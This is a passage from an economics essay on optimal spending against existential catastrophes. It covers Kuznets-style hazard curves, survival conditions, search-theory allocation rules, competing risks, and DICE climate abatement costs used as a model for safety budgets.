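In the December 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner at first spends nothing on safety, because people are poor and value extra consumption highly, and they value survival less than they will later. During this period the hazard rises at the rate $\alpha g$. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, until the planner begins to give up consumption for safety and the hazard falls.

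The paper calls this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve. The economist Simon Kuznets had proposed that inequality first increases and then decreases as a country develops, and environmental economists later applied the idea to pollution. A Kuznets curve for catastrophe risk is a reason to believe in what Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", a dangerous period that humanity can leave behind. According to *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers this the best argument for such a period, though he objects to the 2020 version.

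A hazard rate that peaks and then falls can still leave civilization with no chance of surviving forever, as in the $1/t$ example. In this model, how fast the hazard rate falls depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption declines as people consume more.

### Why utility has to curve enough

Economists use $\gamma$, the curvature of utility, to measure how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption rises. An extra unit at consumption level $C$ is worth $C^{-\gamma}$, so doubling consumption halves that value if $\gamma = 1$ and cuts it to a quarter if $\gamma = 2$.

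Once the planner has begun to spend on safety, the gain from consuming a slightly larger share must equal the cost of the added danger. One percent more consumption adds utility in proportion to $C\times C^{-\gamma}$, or $C^{1-\gamma}$. It also raises the hazard by $\beta$ percent, which costs $\beta\delta v$, where $v$ is the value of civilization's future. The optimal policy therefore satisfies

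$$C^{1-\gamma} = \beta\,\delta\,v.$$

If $\gamma$ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so the value of the future levels off at $1/(\rho(\gamma-1))$, where $\rho$ is the discount rate. The hazard then falls in proportion to $C^{1-\gamma}$, where $C$ is consumption. Consumption in the model grows exponentially in the long run, so the hazard falls exponentially and its total over time is finite.

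At $\gamma = 1$, utility is logarithmic and $v$ grows in proportion to time. The hazard then falls in proportion to $1/t$, just too slowly for cumulative hazard to stay finite. With the paper's other inputs, the hazard approaches exactly $1/t$, so the probability of survival halves whenever the elapsed time doubles. When $\gamma$ is below 1, $v$ grows as fast as $C^{1-\gamma}$ and the hazard settles at a constant level, which is 0.5% a year for $\gamma = 0.5$ under the paper's formula. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that long-run survival is possible if and only if $\gamma$ exceeds 1. They use 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate in macroeconomics.

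The discount rate doesn't appear in this condition. An impatient planner starts later and accepts more risk, but in the long run the hazard falls at the same rate as under a patient planner.

To find that rate, write the hazard function in terms of consumption, as $\bar\delta A^{\alpha-\beta}C^{\beta}$, and substitute it into the condition above. With $v$ roughly constant, $C^{\beta+\gamma-1}$ has to grow in proportion to $A^{\beta-\alpha}$, and consumption grows at the rate

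$$g_C = \frac{\beta-\alpha}{\beta+\gamma-1}\,g.$$

The hazard falls at $\gamma-1$ times the growth rate of consumption. With $\gamma = 1.5$, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and technology growing 2% a year, consumption grows 0.8% a year and the hazard falls 0.4% a year.

The redundancy model gives faster declines with a smaller sacrifice:

| Long-run behavior | Power of the share consumed | Redundant safeguards |
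|---|---|---|
| Growth of consumption | 0.8% a year | Approaches 2% a year |
| Share of output consumed | Falls 1.2% a year | Falls like $1/t$ |
| Hazard rate | Falls 0.4% a year | Falls 1% a year |

Under the power law, the share consumed halves every 58 years, so it shrinks by a factor of about 400 between year 500 and year 1,000. With redundant safeguards, it only roughly halves over the same period, because each extra safeguard per unit of consumption multiplies the hazard by a constant fraction. Consumption can then grow almost as fast as technology, and richer people choose a lower hazard.

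If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, survival is impossible in the power-law model. The hazard is then $\bar\delta C^{\beta}$, so it can fall only if consumption falls. The planner lets consumption level off and uses all further growth to offset new dangers, so the hazard stays constant and catastrophe eventually occurs. A slightly larger $\beta$ makes survival possible but unlikely. With $\beta = 1.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the hazard falls by about 0.06% a year. If it starts at 0.2% and keeps falling at that rate, we calculate a 4% chance that civilization survives forever.

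Slow growth can also make catastrophe certain. Since the hazard falls like $C^{1-\gamma}$, consumption has to grow faster than $t^{1/(\gamma-1)}$, or faster than $t^2$ when $\gamma$ is 1.5. If technology grows like $t^m$, the requirement is

$$m > \frac{\beta+\gamma-1}{(\beta-\alpha)(\gamma-1)}.$$

The paper prints $\alpha-\beta$ in the denominator, which must be a mistake, because it would make the bound negative. With the inputs above, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time, which exponential growth does at any positive rate.

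### The simulated 65% chance of survival

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the power-law model from 1949 onward, with a discount rate of 2% and the values of $\gamma$, $g$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ used above. They set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year to match a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. The hazard peaks at almost 0.18% a year around the middle of this century, when the planner begins to spend on safety. In this simulation, civilization has about a 65% chance of surviving forever from today onward.

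This corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.43. We calculate that less than a tenth of it comes before the peak. The rest builds up over the following centuries, because a hazard that falls by 0.4% a year takes 173 years to halve. The time of perils in this simulation is therefore long, and most of the hazard comes after society has started to act.

The paper also uses the simulation to estimate the value of faster progress. Jumping ten years ahead in technology today skips ten years of hazard totaling 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

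The 65% depends heavily on $\beta$. The outside cost estimate in their appendix implies a $\beta$ of at least about 87. With $\beta = 87$ and everything else unchanged, we calculate that the planner would already be giving up about 3.5% of output today, the hazard would be about 0.005% a year, and the chance of lasting forever would exceed 99%. If the hazard today is in fact 0.1%, either safety spending is far less effective than that estimate implies or current policy is far from optimal. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who made the estimate, argue for the second explanation.

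### State risk and transition risk

The conclusion that growth helps survival depends on the kind of risk. State risk comes from living with a technology, such as nuclear weapons, and accumulates for as long as the technology exists. Transition risk comes from introducing a technology, such as running an experiment for the first time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, calls transition risk step hazard. In that model, slowing AI development adds months of state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged, since the lab still has to take the same steps. During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues.

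For pure state risk, the benefit of speed follows from a change of variables. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, then

$$\int \delta(A)\,dt = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA,$$

where $\dot A$ is the speed of progress. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level and so halves the hazard collected there. Stopping for good at any level with a positive hazard makes catastrophe certain.

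The result requires safety to improve along with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective measures improve independently of technology and multiply the hazard by $(1+t)^{-2}$. If technology makes the danger grow like $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the hazard falls like $(1+t)^{-1.5}$ and its total is finite. If faster technological progress makes the danger grow like $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the hazard falls only like $(1+t)^{-0.5}$, so its total is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

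A similar effect can make it worthwhile to delay AI development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a policy in which a lab first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken. The lab accumulates some state hazard while it waits, but the research lowers the hazard of every later model. One version of this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, even at the lowest productivity of safety research for which its guarantees hold, compared with 75% under full-speed development in the paper's main scenario.

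A transition risk that occurs only once adds a finite amount to cumulative hazard. If introducing one technology carries a 2% chance of catastrophe and life afterwards is safe, civilization has a 98% chance of lasting forever without further safety spending. If such introductions never end, their risks have to shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. Risks that halve each time, starting with 2%, 1% and 0.5%, add up to 4%. But if the first risk is 2% and the later ones are a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on, the total is infinite, for the same reason that it is when hazard falls as $1/t$.

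Jones's "Russian roulette" model of 2016 has a series of this kind. Every proportional increase in technology carries the same risk, so endless growth is fatal, but the planner can stop. When $\gamma$ is above 1, the best plan is to grow to the level

$$\hat A = \left(\frac{\pi+\gamma-1}{\pi}\right)^{1/(\gamma-1)}$$

and stay there, where $\pi$ is the hazard per unit increase in the logarithm of technology. With $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\pi = 0.1$, technology stops at 36 times the level at which life is barely worth living. Today's level in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation is about 9, so the planner would let technology quadruple, at a 13% risk of catastrophe, and then stop. The speed of the climb makes no difference to that risk.

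### The risk-minimizing speed in the 2025 version

The 2024 paper examines whether an acceleration raises or lowers cumulative hazard. To include transition risk, it lets the hazard rate rise with the speed of progress to a power $\zeta$. Without a policy response, going faster lowers cumulative hazard if $\zeta$ is below 1, leaves it unchanged at 1, and raises it above 1. With the best policy, and once safety spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative hazard as long as $\zeta$ is below $1+\beta/(\gamma-1)$, which is 5 in the simulation's values. According to the paper, its hazard function exaggerates this effect because it lets one safety measure cover any number of simultaneous experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can do this, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

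In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead look for the growth rate that minimizes risk. They present the paper as a reply to models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. They argue that if any dangerous technology already exists, the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster progress both raises consumption and lowers cumulative hazard.

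2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the new version, quotes that version's discussion of the case where transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed. Faster growth then raises transition risk while it lowers state risk, so the safest speed is finite, but it remains positive if there is any state risk. Suppose the state hazard is 0.1% a year, and the transition hazard is 0.4% a year at today's speed and rises with the square of speed. The cumulative hazard for an amount of progress that now takes a year is 0.5%. The safest speed is half of today's, where the same progress takes two years and each kind of risk adds 0.2%, for a total of 0.4%. At a quarter of today's speed, the total is back to 0.5%.

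2PM nevertheless concludes that slowing down is safer only under extremely narrow conditions, and that executives should express caution by steering and never by braking. That doesn't follow from a positive best speed, which rules out stopping forever but not slowing down from the current pace. The argument against permanent stagnation also doesn't settle whether a temporary pause for safety research is worthwhile.

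### A permanent floor and a long future

If part of the hazard rate is permanent and no spending can reduce it, catastrophe is eventually certain under every curve, though it may take a very long time. With a permanent floor of 0.01% a year and no other danger, the expected time until catastrophe is 10,000 years, and civilization has an even chance of lasting 6,900 years. Catastrophe is also certain with the $1/t$ hazard from the start of this section, but the expected time is infinite because a few very long futures dominate the average.

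Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural catastrophes out of their survival probability. They cite an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, so a floor on man-made risk well below that level would hardly shorten the expected future.

Expected lifetime and the chance of lasting forever can also favor different policies. If $\gamma$ is below 1, civilization can't last forever in the growth model, but it lasts longer if it stays poor. In the simulation, stopping at the 1949 level of technology would leave a hazard of 0.024% a year and an expected future of about 4,200 years. Growth with $\gamma = 0.5$ would eventually bring the hazard to 0.5% a year, which would leave an expected 200 more years.

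A small floor has little effect on the size of today's budget unless the planner is very patient. At a 2% discount rate, a floor of 0.01% a year lowers the value of a future with constant well-being by only 0.5%. The floor slightly reduces the chance of reaching distant centuries, but the planner already gives those centuries very little weight.

Doubt about whether safety work helps has a different effect from a real floor here, although the two gave the same formula for a budget committed once. Suppose there is an even chance that safety spending makes the hazard fall by 1% a year from 0.2%, and an even chance that it does nothing. Civilization has an 82% chance of lasting forever if the spending works and no chance otherwise, so the overall chance is 41%. A real floor of 0.1% a year would make catastrophe certain. The average of the two hazard rates also never falls below 0.1%, but it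 is misleading because a civilization that has survived for thousands of years is probably one in which safety work was effective.

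## Dividing a budget among several catastrophe channels

A planner with a fixed safety budget has to divide it among catastrophe channels, such as engineered pandemics and loss of control of AI. If the last dollar spent on pandemic defense reduces risk by less than another dollar spent on AI safety would, the planner should move it. Money should keep moving this way until the last dollar reduces risk by the same amount in every channel that gets any. A channel gets nothing if even its first dollar would reduce risk by less than that.

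With exponential curves, the rule has a simple solution. Let channel $i$ have an initial risk $r_i$ and effectiveness $k_i$, and let $\lambda$ be the reduction in risk that the last unit of spending buys. Each funded channel then satisfies

$$k_i r_i e^{-k_i x_i} = \lambda, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x_i = \frac{1}{k_i}\ln\frac{k_i r_i}{\lambda}.$$

A channel with $k_i r_i$ below $\lambda$ gets nothing. The planner chooses $\lambda$ so that the separate budgets add up to the total.

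Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that pandemics and loss of control each carry a 1% risk, and that effectiveness is 2 for pandemic defense and 0.5 for AI safety. At first, spending removes risk at a rate of 2 percentage points per unit in pandemic defense and 0.5 in AI safety, so the budget should go to pandemic defense first. Additional spending there removes more risk until pandemic risk has fallen to a quarter of its initial level, which takes $\ln 4/2$, or 0.69% of GDP a year.

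| Total budget (% of GDP a year) | Pandemic defense | AI safety | Pandemic risk | Loss-of-control risk | Expected loss removed by one more dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.37% | 1.00% | \$7.36 |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.25% | 1.00% | \$5.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.22% | 0.88% | \$4.42 |
| 2.00 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.15% | 0.59% | \$2.96 |
| 4.72 | 1.50 | 3.22 | 0.05% | 0.20% | \$1.00 |

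Once the total budget exceeds 0.69, the planner wants to cut both risks further by the same proportion. AI safety is the less effective channel, and a given proportional cut costs four times as much there, so it gets 80 cents of every additional dollar. At the best total budget of 4.72, AI safety gets more than two thirds of the money, although it gets nothing at budgets up to 0.69.

### When two channels look like one

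Jones distinguishes bad actors who use AI to design a virus from a superintelligent AI that is itself the danger. His model then combines them into one risk, with a single value for the share that spending can remove and a single value for how effective the spending is. To divide a budget between misuse and loss of control, a planner would need separate figures for each, including how much an extra dollar would reduce the risk.

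Pooling can also distort the total budget. In the example, the combined risk starts at 2%, and the first dollars reduce it at a rate of 2 percentage points per unit. An exponential fitted to these two numbers has an effectiveness of 1 and a best budget of 3.0. But the combined risk falls more slowly once some of the money goes to AI safety. Dividing both risks by $e$ costs $1/2 + 1/0.5 = 2.5$ units, so the combined effectiveness drops to $1/2.5$, or 0.4. At a budget of 3.0, the remaining risk is 0.50% instead of the predicted 0.10%. Spending 3.0 instead of the best budget of 4.72 costs society about 0.75% of GDP a year.

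### The same problem in a search for submarines

The US Navy faced this allocation problem in the Second World War, when it had too few ships and aircraft to search everywhere. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives the solution that the mathematician Bernard Koopman wrote up in 1946. A target lies in one of two regions, which have areas $A_1$ and $A_2$ and contain the target with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. The searcher can travel a total distance $L$ and detects targets within a strip of effective width $W$. The problem is to divide $L$ between the regions so as to maximize the chance of finding the target.

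Koopman cautiously assumed that the searcher follows a random course, to allow for navigation errors. *An Introduction to Search Theory* (Braga, 1974) shows why this leads to an exponential. A short stretch of travel $\Delta L$ covers a fraction $W\Delta L/A$ of the region, but some of that strip has already been searched. If all earlier stretches have missed the target, this one finds it with probability $W\Delta L/A$. Each stretch therefore removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of failure, so the chance of missing a target in the region is $e^{-WL/A}$. With perfect navigation, the searcher could fly parallel strips that never overlap, and the chance of failure would fall linearly to zero.

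The searcher wants to minimize the chance of failure,

$$p_1e^{-WL_1/A_1}+p_2e^{-WL_2/A_2}.$$

This is the catastrophe problem with $p_i$ in place of the risk and $W/A_i$ in place of the effectiveness. The search begins where the probability per square mile, $p_i/A_i$, is highest. It extends to the other region only after failed searching has lowered that density to the other region's level. Koopman later described dividing limited effort between two related tasks as a problem that comes up constantly in operations research (*The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, 1953).

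One of Braga's examples illustrates how much the division matters. An aircraft is searching for a target in one of four equal cells, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and can fly far enough to cover half of the total area if its paths never overlap. Spending all the time in the likeliest cell finds the target 35% of the time, and dividing it evenly among the four finds it 39% of the time. Dividing the time in proportion to the probabilities raises this to 44%, or 45% if the least likely cell is skipped. By our calculation, the best division gives 45.6%, with half of the time in the likeliest cell and none in the least likely. A rough division that skips the least likely cell therefore does almost as well as the best one. The division matters even less in the catastrophe example, where splitting a budget of 2 evenly leaves almost the same total risk as the best split.

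Koopman also found that if a search fails and the searcher gets more time, adding the new effort in the best way produces the same total division as planning for the larger effort from the start. In the catastrophe example, a planner who raises the budget from 2 to 3 puts 0.2 of the increase into pandemic defense and 0.8 into AI safety, which gives the same totals as planning for a budget of 3 from the beginning.

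### Power laws spread the money

Under a power law, the first dollar spent on each channel is infinitely valuable, so every channel receives some funding however small the budget is. If all channels have the same elasticity, the planner spends on each in proportion to the risk that remains in it after the spending.

A small danger makes the contrast with exponentials clear. Let loss of control carry a 1% risk and pandemics 0.1%, both at a reference spending of 0.01, with an elasticity of 0.5 for each. The equal-marginal rule gives

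$$\frac{x_{\text{AI}}}{x_{\text{pandemics}}} = \left(\frac{1\%}{0.1\%}\right)^{1/(1+0.5)} = 4.6,$$

so pandemic defense gets 18% of any budget. If both risks instead fell exponentially with an effectiveness of 1, pandemic defense would get nothing until the planner had spent 2.3% of GDP a year on AI safety and cut the larger risk to the size of the smaller one.

Under the shifted power law the first dollar has a finite value, so the planner may again leave small channels without money.

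### S-shaped channels call for concentration

De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, extended Koopman's theory from the exponential to other detection functions. De Guenin considered the exponential fairly realistic for many military searches, but not all searches. Engler gives oil and mineral prospecting as cases where it fails. The best division of effort must satisfy De Guenin's conditions, but with S-shaped curves a bad division can satisfy them too.

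Suppose two channels each follow the logistic curve used earlier, with an expected loss of 5, a threshold of 3.3 and a width of 0.5, and the total budget is 4.3. An even split gives each channel 2.15, well below the threshold, and leaves an expected loss of 9.1 out of 10. Spending everything on one channel leaves 5.6, of which 5.0 comes from the unfunded channel. The even split satisfies the equal-marginal rule because the two channels are identical. But returns are rising in both, so moving a dollar from one to the other reduces the total expected loss, and moving the next dollar reduces it by more.

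Concentrating the budget on one channel is best below 6.6, which is twice the threshold, and splitting it evenly is best above 6.6. At 6.6, every division leaves the same expected loss of 5.0. A small change in the budget can therefore require a complete reallocation, which never happens with exponential forms.

Koopman's result about adding effort later also fails here. Suppose a monitoring system costs 2 and removes 0.3 percentage points of risk, a treaty costs 4 and removes 1 point, and a partial payment toward either achieves nothing. A planner with a budget of 2 should buy the monitoring system. If the budget later rises to a total of 4, it would be best to have bought only the treaty, but the planner has already spent 2 on monitoring and can no longer afford it.

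The case for concentrating the budget on one channel depends on the planner knowing roughly where the thresholds are. If each threshold could lie anywhere between 0.01 and 100, as in the earlier example with logarithmic returns, spreading the money is better. Splitting the budget of 4.3 evenly leaves an expected loss of 4.2, while spending it all on one channel leaves 6.7.

### Surviving one danger only to meet another

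A submarine can be in only one region, so Koopman could add the regions' probabilities. Catastrophes can overlap. If two dangers are independent, with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance of escaping both is

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Two independent risks of 1% give a total risk of 1.99%, so adding them to get 2% causes little error, but the error matters when the risk in one channel is large. Lowering $p_1$ by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by only $1-p_2$ percentage points, because the second catastrophe still happens with probability $p_2$.

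If a 30% risk of nuclear war were a floor that no spending could lower, every other safety program would be worth 30% less. How much this reduces the best budget depends on how effective spending is. For a 2% pandemic risk, the best budget falls from 3.0 to 2.6 at an effectiveness of 1. At an effectiveness of 0.06, it falls from 3.0 to zero, because the first dollar then removes only 84 cents of expected loss.

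Health economists call this competing risks. *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) argues that judging a program such as measles vaccination only by its effect on the target disease may greatly understate its value, because a child protected from measles has more to gain from protection against malaria. Similarly, lowering the risk of nuclear war from 30% to 10% would raise the chance of avoiding it from 70% to 90%, making every other safety program 29% more valuable.

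A working-paper version by Dow, Philipson and colleagues, *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, goes further, arguing that because nobody can die twice, people invest so as to equalize their mortality from different causes. That makes sense when the order of the dangers is clear, since someone whose heart will fail at 60 gains nothing from preventing a cancer that would kill at 80, but it isn't a general rule for dividing a catastrophe budget. In the exponential example, the best split of 2% of GDP leaves one risk four times as large as the other, because reducing it costs four times as much. The economist Chang looked for the conditions that make health investments complements and found that some may become substitutes when those conditions fail.

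Jones suggests including other dangers through the discount factor, since a person who may die of something else has less future to lose. With a discount rate of 2%, an endless future of constant well-being has a present value of 50 years of that well-being. A separate hazard of 1% a year lowers that to 33 years. He thinks the other risks are too small to change his results much.

Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, describe an opposing "dead anyway" effect, in which a person who will probably die has less reason to save money and so will pay more for a small improvement in the odds of survival. Whether this effect cancels the loss in value depends on when people would have used the money. In Jones's model, they enjoy their consumption before the catastrophe, so giving it up hurts whether or not they survive. If the money would only have been useful afterwards,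 a 30% risk of dying from another cause lowers both the expected cost of giving it up and the expected benefit by 30%, so the best budget stays the same.

### Why each project can pass and the whole package fail

Other dangers can also make a catastrophe more important to avert. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, study events that leave people alive but poorer. Their simplest example has two periods and two catastrophes, each of which halves consumption in the second period. With a utility curvature $\gamma$ of 2, society would give up 33% of consumption in both periods to avert a catastrophe if it were the only one. If the other catastrophe will also strike, the figure rises to 40%, because people who have already lost half their consumption suffer more from losing half of the rest.

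Now suppose averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Averting either one alone is worthwhile, since it is worth 40%. But once society has averted one, averting the other is worth only 33%, less than its cost. The best policy is therefore to avert exactly one. Averting both is still better than averting neither, so a planner who compares only those two options would also wrongly avert both.

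For the general case, let $w_i$ be the share of consumption that society would give up to avert catastrophe $i$ while all the others remain, and $\tau_i$ the share that averting it costs. With $\gamma = 2$, define the benefit as $B_i = w_i/(1-w_i)$ and the cost as $K_i = \tau_i/(1-\tau_i)$. The planner should choose the set of projects with the highest value of

$$\frac{1+\sum B_i}{\prod(1+K_i)}.$$

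The benefits of averting several catastrophes add, while the costs multiply. If society is going to avert catastrophe 1, catastrophe 2 is worth averting too only if $B_2/K_2$ exceeds $1+B_1$. This hurdle rises with $B_1$ because society, with one danger gone, expects to be richer and has less to gain from removing the next. The paper attributes the higher hurdle to the sacrifice already made for the first project, but the cost $K_1$ doesn't appear in the hurdle, which would be just as high if the first project were free.

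Choosing the best project first and then looking for the next best doesn't work either. In another of their examples, project A costs 33% of consumption and society would pay 50% for it, while B and C each cost 20% and are worth 37.5%. At $\gamma = 2$, the formula translates directly into an equivalent permanent rise in consumption:

| Projects | Equivalent rise in consumption |
|---|---|
| A | 33% |
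| B | 28% |
| A and B | 39% |
| A, B and C | 37% |
| B and C | 41% |

The best combination leaves out A, the best single project, so a planner who starts with A will never reach it. With many dangers, the only reliable general method is to compare every combination.

The interdependence varies with the size and number of the dangers. A danger that society would pay 5% of consumption to avert raises the hurdle for the next project by only about 5%. But if there are many small catastrophes, and averting each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should stop after averting 17 of them at $\gamma = 2$ and 6 at $\gamma = 4$. With logarithmic utility ($\gamma = 1$), the interdependence disappears, so the planner can judge each project separately.

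Martin and Pindyck apply the formula to mega-viruses, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes, using estimates they describe as rough. Each of the seven is worth averting when considered alone, but at $\gamma = 2$ society should avert only five, leaving out climate change and earthquakes. At $\gamma = 4$, which gives more weight to rare and severe losses, it should avert a climate catastrophe but leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. We calculate that at $\gamma = 2$, averting all seven instead of the best five costs the equivalent of only about 1% of consumption.

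The equal-marginal rule applies again when the planner can reduce each danger partially, the first reductions in every channel are almost free, and complete removal is prohibitively expensive. Every channel then gets some money, and the ratio of marginal benefit to marginal cost is the same in all of them. If instead each further percentage point of reduction costs the same proportion of consumption, the planner generally removes each danger completely or ignores it, and partially reduces at most one.

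In Jones's model, averting one catastrophe that would kill everyone makes averting the next more valuable, because more people live to benefit from it. Economic losses interact in the opposite way, and pandemics that kill only part of the population behave more like them. Martin and Pindyck (2019) estimate that society would give up more than 10% of consumption to avert major pandemics, and a good part of that comes from the separate threat of economic disasters. A planner therefore needs to know whether a catastrophe would leave survivors before deciding whether other dangers raise or lower the value of preventing it.

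### Spending that protects against several dangers

Some safety work reduces risk in several channels at once. Better security at data centers, for instance, could make it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous AI model and harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Martin and Pindyck handle such cases by redefining the catastrophes. If one policy would stop both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, they treat the two as a single danger whose frequency is the sum of their frequencies. If a policy would stop only part of each, they split each danger into the part the policy stops and the part it doesn't, then combine the parts it stops.

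With exponential curves, there is a simple test for a shared program. Let one unit of it lower the two risks with effectiveness $c_1$ and $c_2$, while dedicated spending has effectiveness $k_1$ and $k_2$. If the planner already funds both channels, the last dedicated dollar removes $\lambda$ in each, so the remaining risks are $\lambda/k_1$ and $\lambda/k_2$. The first dollar of the shared program removes $c_1\lambda/k_1 + c_2\lambda/k_2$. It beats dedicated spending if

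$$\frac{c_1}{k_1}+\frac{c_2}{k_2} > 1.$$

A program can pass this test without being the best defense against either danger. In the earlier example, with $k_1 = 2$ for pandemics and $k_2 = 0.5$ for loss of control, a shared program with an effectiveness of 0.45 against each scores $0.225 + 0.9 = 1.125$. Separate reviews of pandemic spending and AI safety spending would both reject it.

With a total budget of 2, the planner should now put 1.38 into the shared program, 0.62 into pandemic defense, and nothing into dedicated AI safety work. Total risk falls from 0.74% to 0.69%. If a program lowers one risk but raises another, as research on dangerous viruses might, the same test applies, with the increase entered as a negative term.

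## Climate abatement costs and backstop technologies as a precedent

Climate economists also need a curve that links spending to the reduction of a danger, and they have much better data for it. The best-known curve is in DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which William Nordhaus first published in 1992. The model's planner gives up some consumption today to cut greenhouse gas emissions and avoid climate damage later. On this curve, the first dollars are extremely productive, and a finite sum eliminates all emissions.

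### The cost function in DICE

Let $\mu$ be the share of emissions that policy prevents. The cost of preventing them, as a share of economic output, is

$$\Lambda = \theta_1\,\mu^{\theta_2}.$$

*Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the latest version, DICE-2023. The exponent $\theta_2$ is 2.6, and $\theta_1$, the cost of cutting emissions to zero, is 11% of output in 2020. Halving emissions costs a sixth as much, or 1.8% of output.

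The value of $\theta_1$ depends on a backstop technology, which can replace all remaining fossil fuels at a known high price. It could be solar power, safe nuclear power or something nobody has discovered yet. If the economy emits $\sigma$ tons per dollar of output, the marginal cost of preventing one more ton is $\theta_1\theta_2\,\mu^{\theta_2-1}/\sigma$. At full abatement this must equal the backstop price $p_B$, so

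$$\theta_1 = \frac{p_B\,\sigma}{\theta_2},$$

a formula that Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, the working-paper version, also give. The division by 2.6 reflects the fact that the average ton costs less to prevent than the last one.

Barrage and Nordhaus set the backstop price at \$515 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2050, in 2019 dollars. They assume it falls by 1% a year until then and by 0.1% a year afterwards, which implies a price of about \$695 in 2020. In 2020 the economy emitted about 0.41 kg per dollar of output, counting all the gases that policy can reduce. Eliminating all these emissions at the backstop price would cost 28 cents per dollar of output, and dividing by 2.6 gives the 11%. Because the backstop price and emissions per dollar of output both decline, the cost of full abatement falls to 2.7% of output by 2100.

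The formula also gives the carbon price needed for any smaller cut, $p_B\,\mu^{1.6}$. These are the figures for 2050, with the last column calculated from the exponent:

| Policy | Emissions prevented | Carbon price per ton | Cost as a share of full abatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement pledges, extended | 27% | \$63 | 3% |
| Best policy in the model | 39% | \$115 | 9% |
| Warming kept below 2 °C | 55% | \$200 | 21% |
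| Full abatement | 100% | \$515 | 100% |

The 2016 version had the same exponent. In its code, published by the software company GAMS, the backstop cost \$550 (in 2010 dollars) in 2015 and fell by 2.5% every five years. RICE, the regional version of the model, uses an exponent of 2.8, according to *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025).

### The same function as a safety curve

DICE gives the cost of a chosen reduction, while a hazard function gives the reduction that a chosen budget buys. To turn one into the other, let $K$ be the cost of removing the whole risk. Removing a share $\mu$ costs $x = K\mu^{2.6}$, so a budget of $x$ removes

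$$\mu = \left(\frac{x}{K}\right)^{1/2.6}.$$

Suppose $K$ is 10 in the running example, close to DICE's figure for 2020. Then spending 0.01% of GDP a year removes 7% of the risk, 0.1% removes 17% and 1% removes 41%. Each doubling of the budget multiplies the share removed by 1.31. A budget of 10% of GDP removes all the risk, which no budget can do if there is a risk floor.

The planner minimizes $K\mu^{2.6} + E(1-\mu)$, where $E$ is the expected loss before any spending. At the best choice, the marginal cost $2.6\,K\mu^{1.6}$ equals $E$. Multiplying both sides by $\mu/2.6$ gives a simple rule for the budget:

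$$x^* = \frac{E\,\mu}{2.6}.$$

The planner spends 38 cents for every dollar of expected loss removed. If $K$ is below $E/2.6$, even the last bit of risk is worth removing and the best budget is $K$. For an expected loss of 20, that threshold is 7.7.

| Cost of removing all the risk, $K$ | Best budget (% of GDP a year) | Share of the risk removed | Budget plus remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
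| 5 | 5.0 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 7.7 | 7.7 | 100% | 7.7 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 85% | 9.6 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 55% | 13.2 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 31% | 16.2 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 20% | 17.5 |

The largest budget in the table, 7.7, is 38% of the expected loss, just above the 37% limit for log-convex curves. This curve can exceed the limit because it reaches zero risk at a finite price. For other exponents, the highest share of the expected loss is $1/\theta_2$.

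The best budget is more sensitive to the exponent than the exponent's narrow range in climate models might suggest. With $K$ at 10, RICE's exponent of 2.8 lowers the best budget from 6.5 to 5.9. An exponent of 2 raises it to 10, and the planner removes all of the risk.

An adviser who saw only today's low spending would probably miss this. At a reference spending of 0.01, with $K$ at 10, the risk is 1.86% and the local elasticity is 0.029. For an exponential curve with those values, the optimal budget is 1.4% of GDP, and the adviser would expect it to reduce the risk to 0.03%. On the DICE-shaped curve, the same budget leaves a risk of 1.07%.

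### Engineering estimates and an assumed curvature

Engineers can build an abatement cost curve from the bottom up. They list ways to cut emissions, such as insulating buildings or replacing coal plants, estimate how many tons each would save and the cost per ton, and sort the list from cheapest to most expensive. The consulting firm McKinsey published a well-known curve of this kind in 2009, with projections for 2030.

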